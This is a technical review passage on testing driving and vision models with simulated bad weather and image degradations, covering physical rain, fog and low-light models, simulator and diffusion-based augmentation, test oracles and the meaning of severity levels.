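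A physical rain model needs the rainfall rate, the range of drop sizes, the exposure time, the speed of the car and the distances in the scene, but it usually simulates only the rain in the air. Real rain also makes the road reflect headlights and lorries throw up spray, and pedestrians carry umbrellas that can hide their heads and shoulders.

Snowflakes fall at roughly 1 metre per second, so a parked car's camera records them as spots. When the car drives at 15 metres per second, its own movement matters more, and flakes ahead become streaks that spread out from the middle of the picture. Simple image operations scatter white specks over the picture and blur them all in one direction, so they don't reproduce this pattern. A physical model would need the size and distance of the flakes, the wind and the car's speed. Drawing every flake as a uniform white disc ignores the irregular shape and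 tumbling of real flakes. Neither method adds other effects of winter, such as snow on the kerb or pedestrians in winter coats.

Simulating drops on the lens doesn't require distances to objects in the scene. Zhou and colleagues map the height of the water across the picture and calculate the slope of its surface at each point. Where the slope is steeper, the program takes the pixel's colour from further away, which imitates the bending of light. It then adds blur and bright reflections. The program's inputs are drop size, bending strength and amount of blur. Each simulated drop takes its colours from the same picture, whereas a real drop gathers light from a much wider angle and can show a street lamp that is outside the frame. The condition "night, wet lens" will therefore look too mild if most of the lamps are out of view.

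### Low light and motion blur

In the dark, a sensor receives few photons, and their number varies by chance. The electronics add another random error, called read noise, when they measure each pixel's charge. Zhou and colleagues multiply the brightness by a small exposure factor, draw a random photon count for each pixel from a Poisson distribution, and add read noise.

Suppose a pixel collects 10,000 photons by day and the read noise is equivalent to 3 photons. Photon counts vary by about the square root of their average, so the total noise is about 100 photons, or 1% of the signal. With an exposure factor of 0.004, which is within the range in SpaceDG, the pixel collects 40 photons. The noise is √(40 + 3²) = 7 photons, or 17.5% of the signal. The simplest operations add the same amount of noise to every pixel, so they do not reproduce this link between brightness and noise.

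A program that simulates low light has to calculate with amounts of light, but image files store brightness on a curve. On a typical curve, half the light gives 73% of the stored value, so halving the stored values removes nearly four fifths of the light. The program has to undo the curve, darken the image and add noise, and then reapply the curve.

Applying a single exposure factor to an image of a sunny street also darkens it uniformly, leaving daytime shadows and adding no headlights. That may be adequate for simulating a dim room, but on a road at night, headlights may light a pedestrian's legs strongly and leave the head dark.

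For over-exposure, the program uses a factor of 7 to 10 and cuts off any value above the sensor's maximum. This removes detail from bright areas, as a low sun does. But SpaceDG does not model lens flare, the light that scatters inside the lens and lowers contrast elsewhere in the picture, so the result only partly reproduces the pedestrian camera's "low sun".

A simple way to simulate motion blur is to average each pixel with its neighbours along a line. This blurs near and far objects equally, although sideways camera movement shifts nearby objects more in the image. For SpaceDG, Zhou and colleagues render the scene from 80 positions along the camera's path during the exposure and average the light. This gives each object the right amount of blur as long as nothing in the scene moves. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and an exposure of 20 milliseconds, a pedestrian crossing 10 metres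 in front of a stationary car at 1.5 metres per second should be blurred by 3 pixels, but the SpaceDG method would leave the pedestrian sharp.

### The order of several degradations

A tester who wants fog, rain, night and a wet lens in one picture has to apply them in the order in which they affect the light. The sequence is close to the four causes in the taxonomy by Becker and colleagues, with the lens placed before the sensor:

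1. Convert the stored pixel values to amounts of light.
2. Apply the effects of the air, such as fog according to distance, and add nearby rain streaks.
3. Apply the effects of the lens, including poor focus and drops.
4. Let the sensor collect light over the exposure, add photon and read noise, and cut off values above its maximum.
5. Apply the camera's processing, such as noise reduction and the brightness curve.
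6. Compress the picture and remove any data lost in transmission.

Reversing two of these steps can give a picture that no camera could take. Suppose a program adds noise with a strength of 0.05 everywhere and then applies fog with *β* = 0.03. The fog equation weakens the noise along with the scene, to 0.037 at 10 metres and 0.011 at 50 metres. The noise then fades with distance, although real noise arises inside the camera. If the program adds drops before fog, the fog covers each drop as if it were as far away as the objects behind it. If the program compresses the picture before blurring it, the lens appears to have blurred the square blocks that compression creates.

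Adding fog to an image can also wrongly turn bright lamps grey. Suppose a headlight 50 metres away is five times as bright as the sensor can record, and the fog at night has a brightness of 0.3. With *t* = 0.22, the light reaching the camera is about 1.35, which the sensor records as its maximum of 1, so the headlight stays white. If the program cuts the headlight off at 1 before it adds the fog, the result is 0.46, which is grey. An ordinary photograph already stores the headlight as 1, so adding fog to it causes the same error whatever the order of the program's steps. Starting from recordings that keep very bright values avoids this error, as well as a second round of noise and compression.

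Even careful software can apply degradations in the wrong order. The SpaceDG program applies defocus blur while it renders the scene and adds haze afterwards. This is harmless when only one of them is present, but an image with both would have sharp-edged haze over a blurred scene, because the lens blur would not have been applied to the haze.

### SpaceDG's mixtures

Zhou and colleagues used their program to test whether 25 vision-language models can still judge distances, directions and sizes in degraded pictures. Their benchmark has nine degradations and 1,102 questions about indoor scenes. Every model scored lower on average with degraded pictures than with clean ones.

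SpaceDG also includes six mixtures of degradations that imitate typical situations. In each, one degradation has its usual strength and the others are milder. The paper reports results on the mixtures for Qwen3-VL-8B and for a version of it trained on SpaceDG. The table gives the original model's accuracy on each mixture in per cent and, for comparison, its lowest accuracy with any one of the same degradations alone.

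| Mixture | Degradations | Accuracy | Lowest result alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night capture | low light, motion blur, low resolution | 31.5 | 36.1 (low light) |
| Hazy long-range view | haze, low resolution, motion blur | 36.2 | 40.1 (motion blur) |
| Wet lens in motion | droplets, motion blur, low light | 32.5 | 36.1 (low light) |
| Backlit movement | over-exposure, motion blur | 44.7 | 40.1 (motion blur) |
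| Motion and poor focus | motion blur, poor focus, low resolution | 39.8 | 38.4 (poor focus) |
| Compressed portrait | poor focus, JPEG compression | 37.4 | 38.4 (poor focus) |

The model averaged 37.0% on the six mixtures, 42.1% on the nine single degradations and 49.1% on clean pictures. It scored 33.5% without any picture, so the night-capture and wet-lens pictures did not measurably help it.

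The averages of 42.1% and 37.0% cover different degradations, since lens distortion, the mildest of the nine, is in none of the mixtures. The drop therefore does not show that the degradations made each other worse. The mixtures' milder settings also explain how two of them could score higher than one of their own parts alone. To measure an interaction, a tester would need results for each degradation alone at the strength used in the mixture.

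The settings are also extreme. The low-resolution pictures, for instance, keep only 2 to 5% of the original scale. People scored 80.4% on clean pictures and 59.5% on degraded ones, so some pictures may no longer contain the answer. The version trained on SpaceDG averaged 62.4% on the mixtures. Most of this improvement probably came from training on the questions, because a version trained only on clean pictures scored about 65% on the single degradations, compared with 66.1% for the SpaceDG version.

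Zhou and colleagues chose the mixtures by hand, and the mixtures contain 11 of the 36 possible pairs of degradations. The missing pairs include haze with droplets on the lens, which the pedestrian camera would be exposed to in any foggy drizzle.

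## Producing degraded inputs with simulators and generative models

A driving simulator starts from a three-dimensional model of the road, lamps and pedestrians instead of a finished photograph, and calculates the picture that a camera on the car would record. The model gives the distance to every object, so the simulator can apply the right amount of fog to each one. It also gives the exact outline of every pedestrian, so nobody needs to draw boxes by hand. The tester can run a scene twice, with the same pedestrian stepping off the same kerb, and change only the fog.

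Simulated scenes also move, and the driving software can control the simulated car. In such a closed-loop test, the software steers or brakes in response to each frame, and the next frame shows the result, so the tester can see whether a misperception leads to a crash. Missing a pedestrian in one frame out of thirty may do no harm, but first detecting the pedestrian from ten metres away may be fatal, even if the software detects them in every frame after that.

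### One run in CARLA

Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, used the open-source simulator CARLA to test how weather and obstructions affect the detection of a stop sign. They did the work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. One of their runs, Experiment 325, had these steps:

1. They set precipitation to 66.67% of CARLA's scale and the sun to 10 degrees below the horizon, with no cloud or fog. A parked ambulance partly hid the sign.
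2. The car drove towards the sign at 30 miles per hour while CARLA rendered the view from its front camera.
3. Five object detectors searched each frame for the sign. The program replaced any confidence below 0.20 with zero.
4. The program calculated the average and the standard deviation of the five confidences at each distance.
5. It compared the average with a threshold of 0.75, which the detectors had to reach before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, its stopping distance.

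At 25.55 metres, the average was close to zero. It rose to 0.68 at 16.55 metres, fell to 0.55 three metres later, and passed 0.75 only at about 12.55 metres, too late for the car to stop. The car held its speed regardless of the detectors' output, so the test was not closed-loop, and the crash was inferred from the stopping distance.

That distance has two parts, the distance covered during the reaction time and the braking distance:

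*sd* = *sr* / 3.6 + *s*² / (250*f*)

Here *s* is the speed in km/h, *r* the reaction time in seconds and *f* the friction between tyre and road. At 48.3 km/h, with a reaction time of one second, the car needs about 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt (*f* = 0.75) and 51 metres on wet asphalt (*f* = 0.25). Vassilev and colleagues report both distances but used the dry-road distance in every simulated run, including those in rain. On a wet road, a detector that passes the test could therefore still recognise the sign about 25 metres too late.

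The average is also hard to apply to any single detector. If four detectors detect the sign with 0.9 confidence and the fifth misses it, the average is 0.72 and the run fails, although a car using any of the first four would have recognised the sign.

### Fog, a low sun and a parked ambulance

The first set of experiments combined three levels of each of five weather parameters with four degrees of obstruction, which gives 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. Cloud, precipitation and fog were set to 0, 33 or 67% of their scales. The sun was in one of three compass directions, at an altitude of −10, 23 or 57 degrees. A second set of 1,056 scenarios used the full range of each scale and added obstructions such as trees, bushes and graffiti.

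Fog density and the sun's altitude had the greatest effect among the weather parameters. Vassilev and colleagues plotted the standard deviation of the confidences for each of the ten pairs of parameters and found that it was high in dense fog with the sun below the horizon. The average confidence of YOLOv8, one of the detectors, also fell as the fog thickened, at every degree of obstruction.

The ranking depends partly on the ranges Vassilev and colleagues chose. The three sun altitudes ran from night to full day, while cloud cover stopped at two thirds of its scale. The standard deviation is also an awkward measure of difficulty, because it is close to zero when all five detectors miss the sign. They recognise this and treat a low average with a low deviation as a sign of systemic failure. They describe selected runs in detail but do not give the share of all scenarios that failed.

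The selected runs also suggest that the ambulance impaired detection more than the weather did. In clear daylight with the ambulance in place, the detectors' average confidence passed 0.75 only at about 13.5 metres. In another run with the same ambulance but with heavy cloud, moderate rain, moderate fog and darkness, it passed 0.75 at 11 to 12 metres, about two metres closer.

Vassilev and colleagues also drove a real car towards a stop sign with a person standing partly in front of it. At 25 miles per hour, the detectors did not report the sign until the car was inside its stopping distance of 19 metres. This supports the simulated results for obstructed signs but provides no evidence about CARLA's fog, because they report no change of weather between the real runs. They also acknowledge that the simulator's weather effects are simplified.

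### Rain under a clear sky

Experiment 325, which had heavy rain, is one of 216 scenarios out of 972 that combine some rain with no clouds.

Such combinations come from the way simulators store weather. CARLA has separate settings for cloudiness, precipitation, puddles, wetness, fog density and the sun's altitude. All except the sun's altitude start at zero, so a tester who raises only the precipitation gets rain falling from a blue sky onto a dry road. According to the documentation of Scenic, a language for describing test scenes, wind in CARLA changes the direction of the raindrops but doesn't affect the car's movement. Vassilev and colleagues say their precipitation setting includes puddles and drops on the camera, so they apparently linked these, but not cloudiness, to the rain.

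ASAM's *Class Weather*, part of a standard format for exchanging test scenarios, has separate, optional entries for cloud cover, temperature, sun and fog. The temperature may be anything from 170 to 340 kelvin, or about −103 to 67 °C. By contrast, rain and snow in the sky-rendering software trueSKY depend on the position and thickness of a cloud, according to its maker, Simul.

A tester can link the sliders with a short program that takes a rainfall rate, sets a minimum cloud cover, wets the road and the lens, and lowers tyre friction. The road and lens should stay wet for a while after the rain stops, so the program needs both recent and current weather.

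Setting rain and cloud cover separately in a simulator helps find the causes of perception errors. Heavy rain from a clear sky is rare outdoors, but comparing it with the same rain under dark clouds separates the effects of the drops and the darkness, which are mixed together in recordings of real rain.

CARLA has no settings for temperature, snow or drops on the lens. Its settings therefore distinguish only 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 of the pedestrian camera's 108 conditions: dry or rain, clear or fog, and three kinds of light. The tester could add drops to the finished frames with an image operation, but would need another simulator or a generative model for snow.

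### What whole drives revealed

Testers can also apply simple image operations to each frame of a simulated drive. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, collected 38 kinds of operation from the literature and kept 32. They removed those that made the road unrecognisable or the correct answer unclear. They also left out zoom blur because it took 96 milliseconds per frame, and a simulator running at 30 frames per second allows only 33.

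The experiments tested two kinds of model, SegFormer and DAVE-2. SegFormer assigns each pixel to a class, such as road or vehicle. It was scored on single pictures by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area the two regions cover. If two regions of 100 pixels share 80, the IoU is 80 / 120, or 0.67. DAVE-2 turns camera pictures directly into steering and throttle commands. For each operation, it drove ten roads at five severities, or 50 drives, in each of two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. A drive failed if the car left the road or took more than 200 seconds.

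| Operation | SegFormer, average IoU | DAVE-2 in Udacity, successful drives | DAVE-2 in Donkey Car, successful drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| JPEG compression | 0.59 | 66% | 98% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| False colour | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |

In Udacity, DAVE-2 drove well with impulse noise but left the road in 35 of 50 drives with snow, whereas the single-picture scores had suggested that impulse noise was a concern and snow was not. Part of this contrast must come from the models, because SegFormer and DAVE-2 have different tasks and training. A fairer comparison would score DAVE-2's steering commands on single pictures and then let it drive. The results also differed between the two simulators. Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute this to how the simulated cars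 move, since Udacity models wheel friction and Donkey Car does not.

Driving also exposed kinds of failure that scores on single images cannot capture. With JPEG compression, 16 of the 17 failed drives in Udacity ended because the car ran out of time, not because it left the road. With motion blur, 84% of the drives succeeded, but average jitter in those drives, a measure of how unsteadily the car keeps its place in the lane, rose from 2.8% to 46%.

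Lambertenghi and colleagues then trained both models further on altered pictures and tested them in simulated weather. DAVE-2's success rate in fog rose from 14 to 57%. Some of that improvement may come from the extra roads in the new training data, because its success rate in clear weather also rose, from 64 to 78%. The paper reports a rise from 5 to 85% under a dark sky, but the 5% is probably a misprint. The paper also counts seven failures under a dark sky before the extra training, which corresponds to a success rate of 50%, judging by its figures for other weather.

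### Translating clear pictures into bad weather

Building a new kind of weather into a simulator takes expert work, whereas generative models learn its appearance from pictures. The older method, unpaired image translation, needs one collection of clear pictures and another of, say, snowy ones, which may show different streets. One network, *G*, turns a clear picture *x* into a snowy picture *G*(*x*), and another, *F*, does the reverse. Two more networks are trained to distinguish generated pictures from real ones, while *G* and *F* are trained to produce pictures that these networks classify as real. Training a cycle-consistent network also penalises any difference between *F*(*G*(*x*)) and *x*, to keep *G* from producing an unrelated snowy street.

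DeepRoad, a tool from 2018, tested steering models on images that neural networks had translated from one weather condition to another. Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* that DeepRoad needed a set of images for each new condition and tested models only on individual images, not in closed-loop driving.

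Only the mapping back from snow to clear weather constrains *G* to preserve the content of the picture, and this constraint is weak. *G* can encode a pedestrian as a faint pattern that *F* can decode but a person cannot see. *G* also learns every difference between the two collections, wanted or not. If the snowy pictures contain few pedestrians, *G* may remove pedestrians along with the dry road. The method also offers no control over severity, since the snow comes out about as heavy as in the training pictures.

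### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. To create a new picture, it starts with pure noise and removes it in steps, each guided by a text prompt such as "a road at night". Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt. *AI-Augmented Metamorphic Testing for Comprehensive Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique, 2025) proposes using such a model to change the weather or light in a road picture without changing the lane, then checking whether the driving system's output stays the same.

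Baresi and colleagues tested three ways of keeping the road unchanged, using pictures from the Udacity simulator:

- In instruction editing, the model receives the picture and an instruction such as "change season to autumn". One setting controls how closely it keeps to the picture and another how closely it follows the text. Neither guarantees that any part stays the same, and with too much weight on the text the road can change shape.
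- In inpainting, the simulator supplies a mask of the road. The model keeps those pixels and repaints everything else.
- Inpainting with refinement adds noise to the inpainted picture and cleans it again. A map of the edges in the original picture steers this second pass, so the road can change in colour while roughly keeping its outline.

For the pedestrian camera, inpainting with a road mask would repaint the pedestrians. If the tester added them to the mask, they and the road would still appear in clear daylight while the rest of the image showed a foggy night. An edge map keeps the pedestrians' outlines, but it also steers the model towards restoring distant outlines that fog should weaken. A depth map, which this type of model can also accept, would be a better guide for fog.

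None of the settings controls severity in physical terms. The text setting determines how strongly the picture follows the word "fog", and a higher value may give denser fog, a different road or both. Converting that value into metres of visibility requires measuring the generated pictures.

To find invalid pictures, Baresi and colleagues used another network to mark the road in the original and edited pictures, and discarded the edit if the two road areas differed too much. Between 52% and 99% of the edited pictures passed, depending on the method. Inpainting had the highest pass rate, as expected, because it copies the road from the original.

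Participants also judged whether the road was the same in 108 pairs of pictures, half of which the validator had accepted. At least two thirds of them agreed on 87 pairs. The validator had accepted 51 of these, and participants judged three of the 51 (6%) invalid. The paper reports 3% because it divides the three errors by all 87 pairs. The validator had also rejected 16 of the 64 pairs that participants considered valid. It checks only the road, so it would accept a picture that had lost a pedestrian.

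Diffusion models take seconds per picture and can make consecutive frames look quite different. Baresi and colleagues therefore trained a fast translation network to imitate the diffusion model for each method and condition, and connected it to the simulator. The simulator still calculated the car's movement, while the driving system received the altered pictures. They left out snow because a slippery road might require different steering.

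Four lane-keeping systems each drove in nine conditions, and each condition was made with three methods, for a total of 108 simulations. The systems collided or left the lane 600 times, which according to the paper is 20 times the number of failures found with the simulator's own conditions. A second experiment, with a city-driving system in CARLA, produced 25 red-light violations and three collisions that earlier tests had not found.

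The 600 failures are limited evidence about bad weather. Only two of the nine conditions, night and dust storm, are clear degradations. The others include summer, desert and forest, which change the scenery more than they hide the road. The number of failures also depended heavily on how the images were generated. In the same nine conditions, DAVE-2 failed 107 times with instruction editing and 12 times with inpainting. People rated the instruction-edited images as less realistic, and Baresi and colleagues concede that this may have misled the driving systems. Some of those 107 failures may never occur on a real road. A tester could check which ones recur with a second generator.

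### Video world models

A video world model generates the next frames of a drive from the previous frames, the car's actions and often a text prompt. It can therefore create the whole scene and respond to the driving software without an engineer first building a three-dimensional town. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists GAIA-1, from the British developer Wayve, among the best-known examples for driving. These models appeal to testers, who can request weather that test crews seldom encounter.

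The tester can fix the map, the route, the starting situation and the text, but the rest of the drive depends on random numbers and on what the car does. The weather or traffic may also differ from the request. In an example from Cui and colleagues, a tester asks for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night and gets a daytime scene with only vehicles. Severity again depends on the wording, and "heavy fog" has no fixed density.

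Errors in simulated motion are harder to notice than errors in simulated weather. Baresi and colleagues object that models which learn physics from recorded driving may have had no examples of collisions or of cars leaving the road, so they cannot simulate those failures properly. A model trained on few drives in freezing fog has a similar problem rendering the fog, and the tester may have no real images to compare with the model's output.

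Cui and colleagues propose separately counting the conditions a tester requests, those that appear, and those that appear in at least one valid, non-duplicate run. Suppose a tester requests twelve conditions and ten appear, two of them only in runs with visible errors. Then 83% of the requested conditions appeared, but only 67% have a usable test.

They tried this on DriveArena, where a traffic program moves the vehicles and a generative model called WorldDreamer draws the camera pictures. They made 360 requests, covering two driving systems and six text descriptions. The platform fully delivered 304 of them and partly delivered 56, or 16%. On different routes, it fully delivered 74 of 80 requests. Even a fully delivered run needs checking for errors in the generated scene before it counts as a test. For example, if a generated pedestrian disappears in the next frame, the car was not wrong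 to brake.

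## Setting severity and knowing the correct answer

A model's mistake on a generated picture is evidence against the model only if the picture could occur in operation and still contains enough information to work out the correct answer. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) defines an inference error as a deviation between the model's output and the expected result. When a program adds fog to a clear picture, the density of the fog determines whether the expected result stays the same.

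The pedestrian in the dark coat from the earlier example differs from the wall behind by 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. In fog with *β* = 0.03 per metre, the difference shrinks to 0.02 at 100 metres and 0.001 at 200 metres. An ordinary picture file stores 256 levels of brightness, so at 100 metres the coat is about five levels darker than the wall, which camera noise can easily hide. At 200 metres the difference is a quarter of one level, and after rounding, the coat and the wall usually have the same value. Practically no model could find this pedestrian, so counting the miss would only lower every model's score. The picture can still test the warning function, for which the correct output is a report of poor visibility.

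Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input valid if a domain expert can confidently give it one of the labels the model is meant to use. They distinguish this from realism, since an altered photograph of a dog can look very strange and still obviously show an animal. Someone testing a camera for bad weather needs images that are both valid and realistic. An image of a clearly recognisable pedestrian in physically impossible fog is valid by this definition, but it is little help in predicting how the camera will perform on the road.

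### Four sources of the correct answer

The correct answer for an altered picture is usually taken from the label of the clean original, which remains correct for every object that the degradation neither hides nor moves. Some operations, such as the "elastic transform" in ImageNet-C, move objects by stretching small regions of the picture. Becker and colleagues point out that the boxes around the objects stay where they were. Part of the measured loss then comes from the mismatch between boxes and objects. Stretching the boxes in the same way would fix this, but there is no such simple fix when a generative model has added or removed a pedestrian.

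A test with clean labels can also count a guess as a success. Suppose fog completely hides a pedestrian at a crossing, and the model reports one there because crossings in its training data usually had pedestrians. The test scores the detection as correct, although the model would have reported a pedestrian even if the crossing behind the fog had been empty.

The second oracle is a metamorphic relation, a rule about how the outputs for two related inputs should compare. For thin fog, the rule could be that the model reports the same objects with and without it. The rule needs no labels, so a manufacturer can apply it to huge numbers of recordings. But it checks only consistency. If the pedestrian camera misses 40 of 1,000 pedestrians in clear air, and the same 40 plus another 30 in fog, the rule reveals only 30 of the 70 failures in fog. If the model detected ten of the original 40 in fog,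 the rule would count those ten correct detections as failures.

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example with three pictures and six versions of them at other brightness levels. The classifier ResNet-50 correctly labelled one of the three originals and two of the six altered versions. Five of its six answers for the altered versions matched its answers for the originals, so it was 83% consistent and 33% correct.

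In dense fog the model should not report all the objects it reports in the clear image, because some are no longer visible. A test can still use a weaker rule, under which adding fog may remove distant objects from the output but should not add new ones or remove pedestrians within a few metres.

Testers can also compare several models. DeepXplore, a program that searches for inputs that cause mistakes, originally looked for pictures on which models disagreed. If two models detect a pedestrian and a third does not, at least one of them is wrong. This check fails when the models make the same mistake. Suppose three models each miss 10% of pedestrians in fog. If their misses were independent, all three would miss the same pedestrian only once in a thousand cases. But they receive the same foggy picture and were probably trained on similar data, and if they all miss the same 10%, they never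 disagree. Treating the majority answer as correct is also risky, because two older models can be wrong where a better new one is right.

The fourth oracle is a simulator's record of the scene. It includes pedestrians behind lorries and beyond the limit of visibility, so a tester who uses the full list will count misses that no camera could avoid. *SenseWeather* (Ke, Huang and colleagues, 2026) took its labels from the simulator's records and removed views in which the target was poorly visible or cut off by the edge of the frame. A tester has to check visibility in the degraded picture as well as the clear one, because an object that is easy to see in clear air can vanish in dust. This is fairly easy because the simulator can calculate each pedestrian's remaining contrast, as in the dark coat example, and mark those below a chosen level as hidden.

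The four oracles fail in different ways, so combining them helps. For instance, a tester could apply the metamorphic rule to all recordings and ask a person to label only those where the output changed, plus a random sample of the rest to catch consistent mistakes.

### What "severity 3" means

Whether the answer survives depends on the strength of the degradation, but most software states strength only as a level from 1 to 5. Becker and colleagues measured what these levels do. They applied 59 operators, each at five levels, to 5,000 photographs from COCO, a standard collection for object detection. Nineteen operators follow ImageNet-C, 24 come from research on how people judge picture quality, and 16 imitate faults in real cameras and their electronics. For each level, they compared the degraded pictures with the clean originals by three measures:

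- Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) depends on the average squared difference between the pixels, *MSE*, and the largest possible pixel value, *M*. The formula is PSNR = 10 log₁₀(*M*² / *MSE*), in decibels (dB). At 20 dB, the typical error is 10% of the brightness range, and each 6 dB less doubles the error.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches. Identical pictures score 1, so Becker and colleagues report 1 − SSIM as the strength of the degradation.
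- Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) passes both pictures through a trained neural network and compares the network's internal responses. Identical pictures score 0.

The table gives the PSNR for six of the operators in the ImageNet-C family. A lower value means a stronger change.

| Operator | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 28.1 | 27.2 | 26.7 | 25.5 | 24.4 |
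| Gaussian blur | 27.5 | 24.3 | 22.9 | 21.9 | 20.8 |
| Spatter | 38.7 | 24.8 | 22.5 | 19.1 | 16.9 |
| Fog | 13.9 | 12.9 | 12.3 | 12.2 | 11.8 |
| Frost | 12.4 | 10.6 | 9.7 | 10.3 | 9.8 |
| Elastic transform | 14.4 | 12.8 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 18.2 |

At level 3, the typical pixel error is about 5% of the brightness range for JPEG compression and 33% for frost. The steps between levels are also unequal within a single operator. Spatter changes far more between levels 1 and 2 than between any later pair, and fog hardly changes after level 3. Frost is milder at level 4 than at level 3, and the elastic transform is strongest at level 2.

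Two of the operators are called "Gaussian blur", one from the ImageNet-C family and one from ARNIQA, a program that rates picture quality. They use different settings, and their levels do not match. The ImageNet-C version is meant to stress models, while ARNIQA's levels are meant to look evenly spaced to people. A report that a detector "withstands Gaussian blur at severity 3" is therefore incomplete without the name of the software.

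The measures can disagree. The heaviest Gaussian noise changed the pictures less than the lightest fog did by SSIM (0.067 against 0.163), but much more by LPIPS (0.664 against 0.206). PSNR can also overstate a harmless change, since brightening a whole picture by a tenth of the pixel range gives 20 dB but may not hide anything. These values are useful for comparing software and finding severity levels that are in the wrong order, but Becker and colleagues do not treat them as measures of how hard a picture is for a detector. For fog, visibility in metres is a more useful scale.

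All three measures need a clean original, which a recording of real fog doesn't have. Other programs rate quality from a single picture. *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network Robustness* (Drenkow and Unberath, 2025) tested how well four of them predicted whether each of three classifiers would be right about a picture from ImageNet-C. The scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.60, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect prediction. The paper explains that a rating and a classifier both depend on the picture but may use different features of it, so the rating won't necessarily rise and fall with the classifier's accuracy. A tester therefore can't safely use such a rating to sort real recordings into "easy" and "hard".

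### Stronger weather did not always mean worse detection

Testers often save effort by using only the highest severity, reasoning that a model that copes with the densest fog will also cope with thinner fog. This holds if performance falls steadily as the weather gets worse, and SenseWeather tests that assumption directly.

Ke and colleagues used the simulator AirSim to render scenes such as docks and an oil refinery. They fixed ten viewpoints and raised the intensity of rain, snow, dust and fog from 0.1 to 1.0, keeping everything else in the scene the same, which gave 400 sets of pictures. The average pixel error rose almost steadily with intensity in each kind of weather, but much more in fog and dust than in rain and snow, so the same intensity setting, such as 0.8, produces different amounts of error in different weather.

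Five object detectors then searched the pictures for objects named in a text prompt. Ke and colleagues scored the detectors by AP50, which rises with correct detections and falls with false ones. A detection counts as correct if the IoU of its box with the true box is at least 0.5. Ke and colleagues also calculated the rank correlation between weather intensity and score, which would be −1 if every increase in intensity lowered the score. The correlation was weak, and the scores often rose again as the weather got worse.

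This is a warning more than a general result. Each kind of weather had only ten viewpoints, so a few objects could change a score noticeably. The results also include pictures that restoration programs had already tried to clean, which may have weakened the weather's effect. Some detectors did poorly even on clear pictures. In the larger main test, YOLO-World scored 7.5% on clear pictures and 5.7% on degraded ones, which leaves little room for a steady decline. But the scenes were identical at every intensity, so differences between scenes can't explain the rises.

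A detector could plausibly improve in thicker fog, because fog hides the distant signs and windows that a model may confuse with people, and a pedestrian ten metres away then stands out against plain grey. In the main test, one vision-language model was slightly better at judging whether an object was present in degraded pictures (73.8%) than in clear ones (73.5%). The difference is tiny, but it is another reason not to treat a model's answer on the clear picture as correct.

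Testing only at the highest severity can miss failures in moderate weather, which the car will encounter most often. Suppose the pedestrian camera misses 2% of pedestrians in clear air, 15% at 200 metres visibility and 9% at 100 metres. A tester who used only the densest fog would record 9% and assume that thinner fog was safer. Pedestrians are also most likely to be hidden at the highest severity, so more of the recorded failures may be unavoidable. For frost, level 5 isn't the strongest corruption as measured by PSNR. It is safer to test several severities and report the result for each one.

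### Using human sight to set the limit

Hu and colleagues propose that if degrading an input doesn't affect people's answers, it shouldn't affect the model's. To apply this rule, they needed a scale of visible change and an experiment to find the point on it at which people begin to fail.

Their scale, Δ*v*, runs from 0 to 1. It is 0 if the change is invisible or improves the picture. Otherwise it is 1 minus the visual information fidelity, a measure of how much of the original's visual information remains. They chose eight kinds of change, including frost, blur and brightness, after checking candidates against the CV-HAZOP list. The experiment had these steps:

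1. For each kind of change, they took 1,000 photographs and altered each by a random amount, so that the results covered the whole range of Δ*v*.
2. Participants recruited online saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patch of noise, and chose "car" or "not car". About 2,000 people took part in the study.
3. Five people judged each picture, and nobody saw two versions of the same one.
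4. Hu and colleagues sorted the answers by Δ*v*, smoothed the results, and found the value at which people did significantly worse than on the originals.

For frost, people's accuracy began to fall at Δ*v* = 0.84, so the first requirement is that a model's average accuracy on pictures with frost up to 0.84 must be no lower than on the clean pictures. A second requirement uses the metamorphic rule and needs no labels for the model's test pictures. People's answers stayed consistent up to 0.91, so the model's answers should be as stable across that range as they are for barely visible changes.

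None of the 13 classifiers that Hu and colleagues checked met the requirements with 95% confidence, but some came close. ResNet-50 recognised cars in frost with 99.1% accuracy, but needed 99.6%. One model for CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images, fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed. Even small shortfalls are worth examining, because the requirement averages over the whole range, so half a percentage point could come from a steep fall just below the limit.

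The method also shows that ImageNet-C's frost, Gaussian noise and defocus blur all stop short of the severity at which people begin to fail, while its brightness changes go past it. A model could therefore pass the benchmark's frost test and still fail in heavier frost that people can handle.

The limits apply only to the task and the kind of picture in the experiment. For frost on CIFAR-10, the limit was 0.61 instead of 0.84. The pedestrian camera's makers would have to repeat the experiment with pedestrians on roads and decide how long people may look at each picture. A fifth of a second makes the comparison with the model fair, but a driver looks for longer and sees the pedestrian move, so the limits may be lower than a real driver's.

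Hu and colleagues accept that matching people may seem too hard for current models. An engineer could object that it is too easy a standard for a car with both lidar and an infrared camera, since lidar works in complete darkness and the camera can pick out a warm body. If the test leaves out every picture that people can't interpret, it leaves out the conditions in which such a car is supposed to be safer than a human driver.

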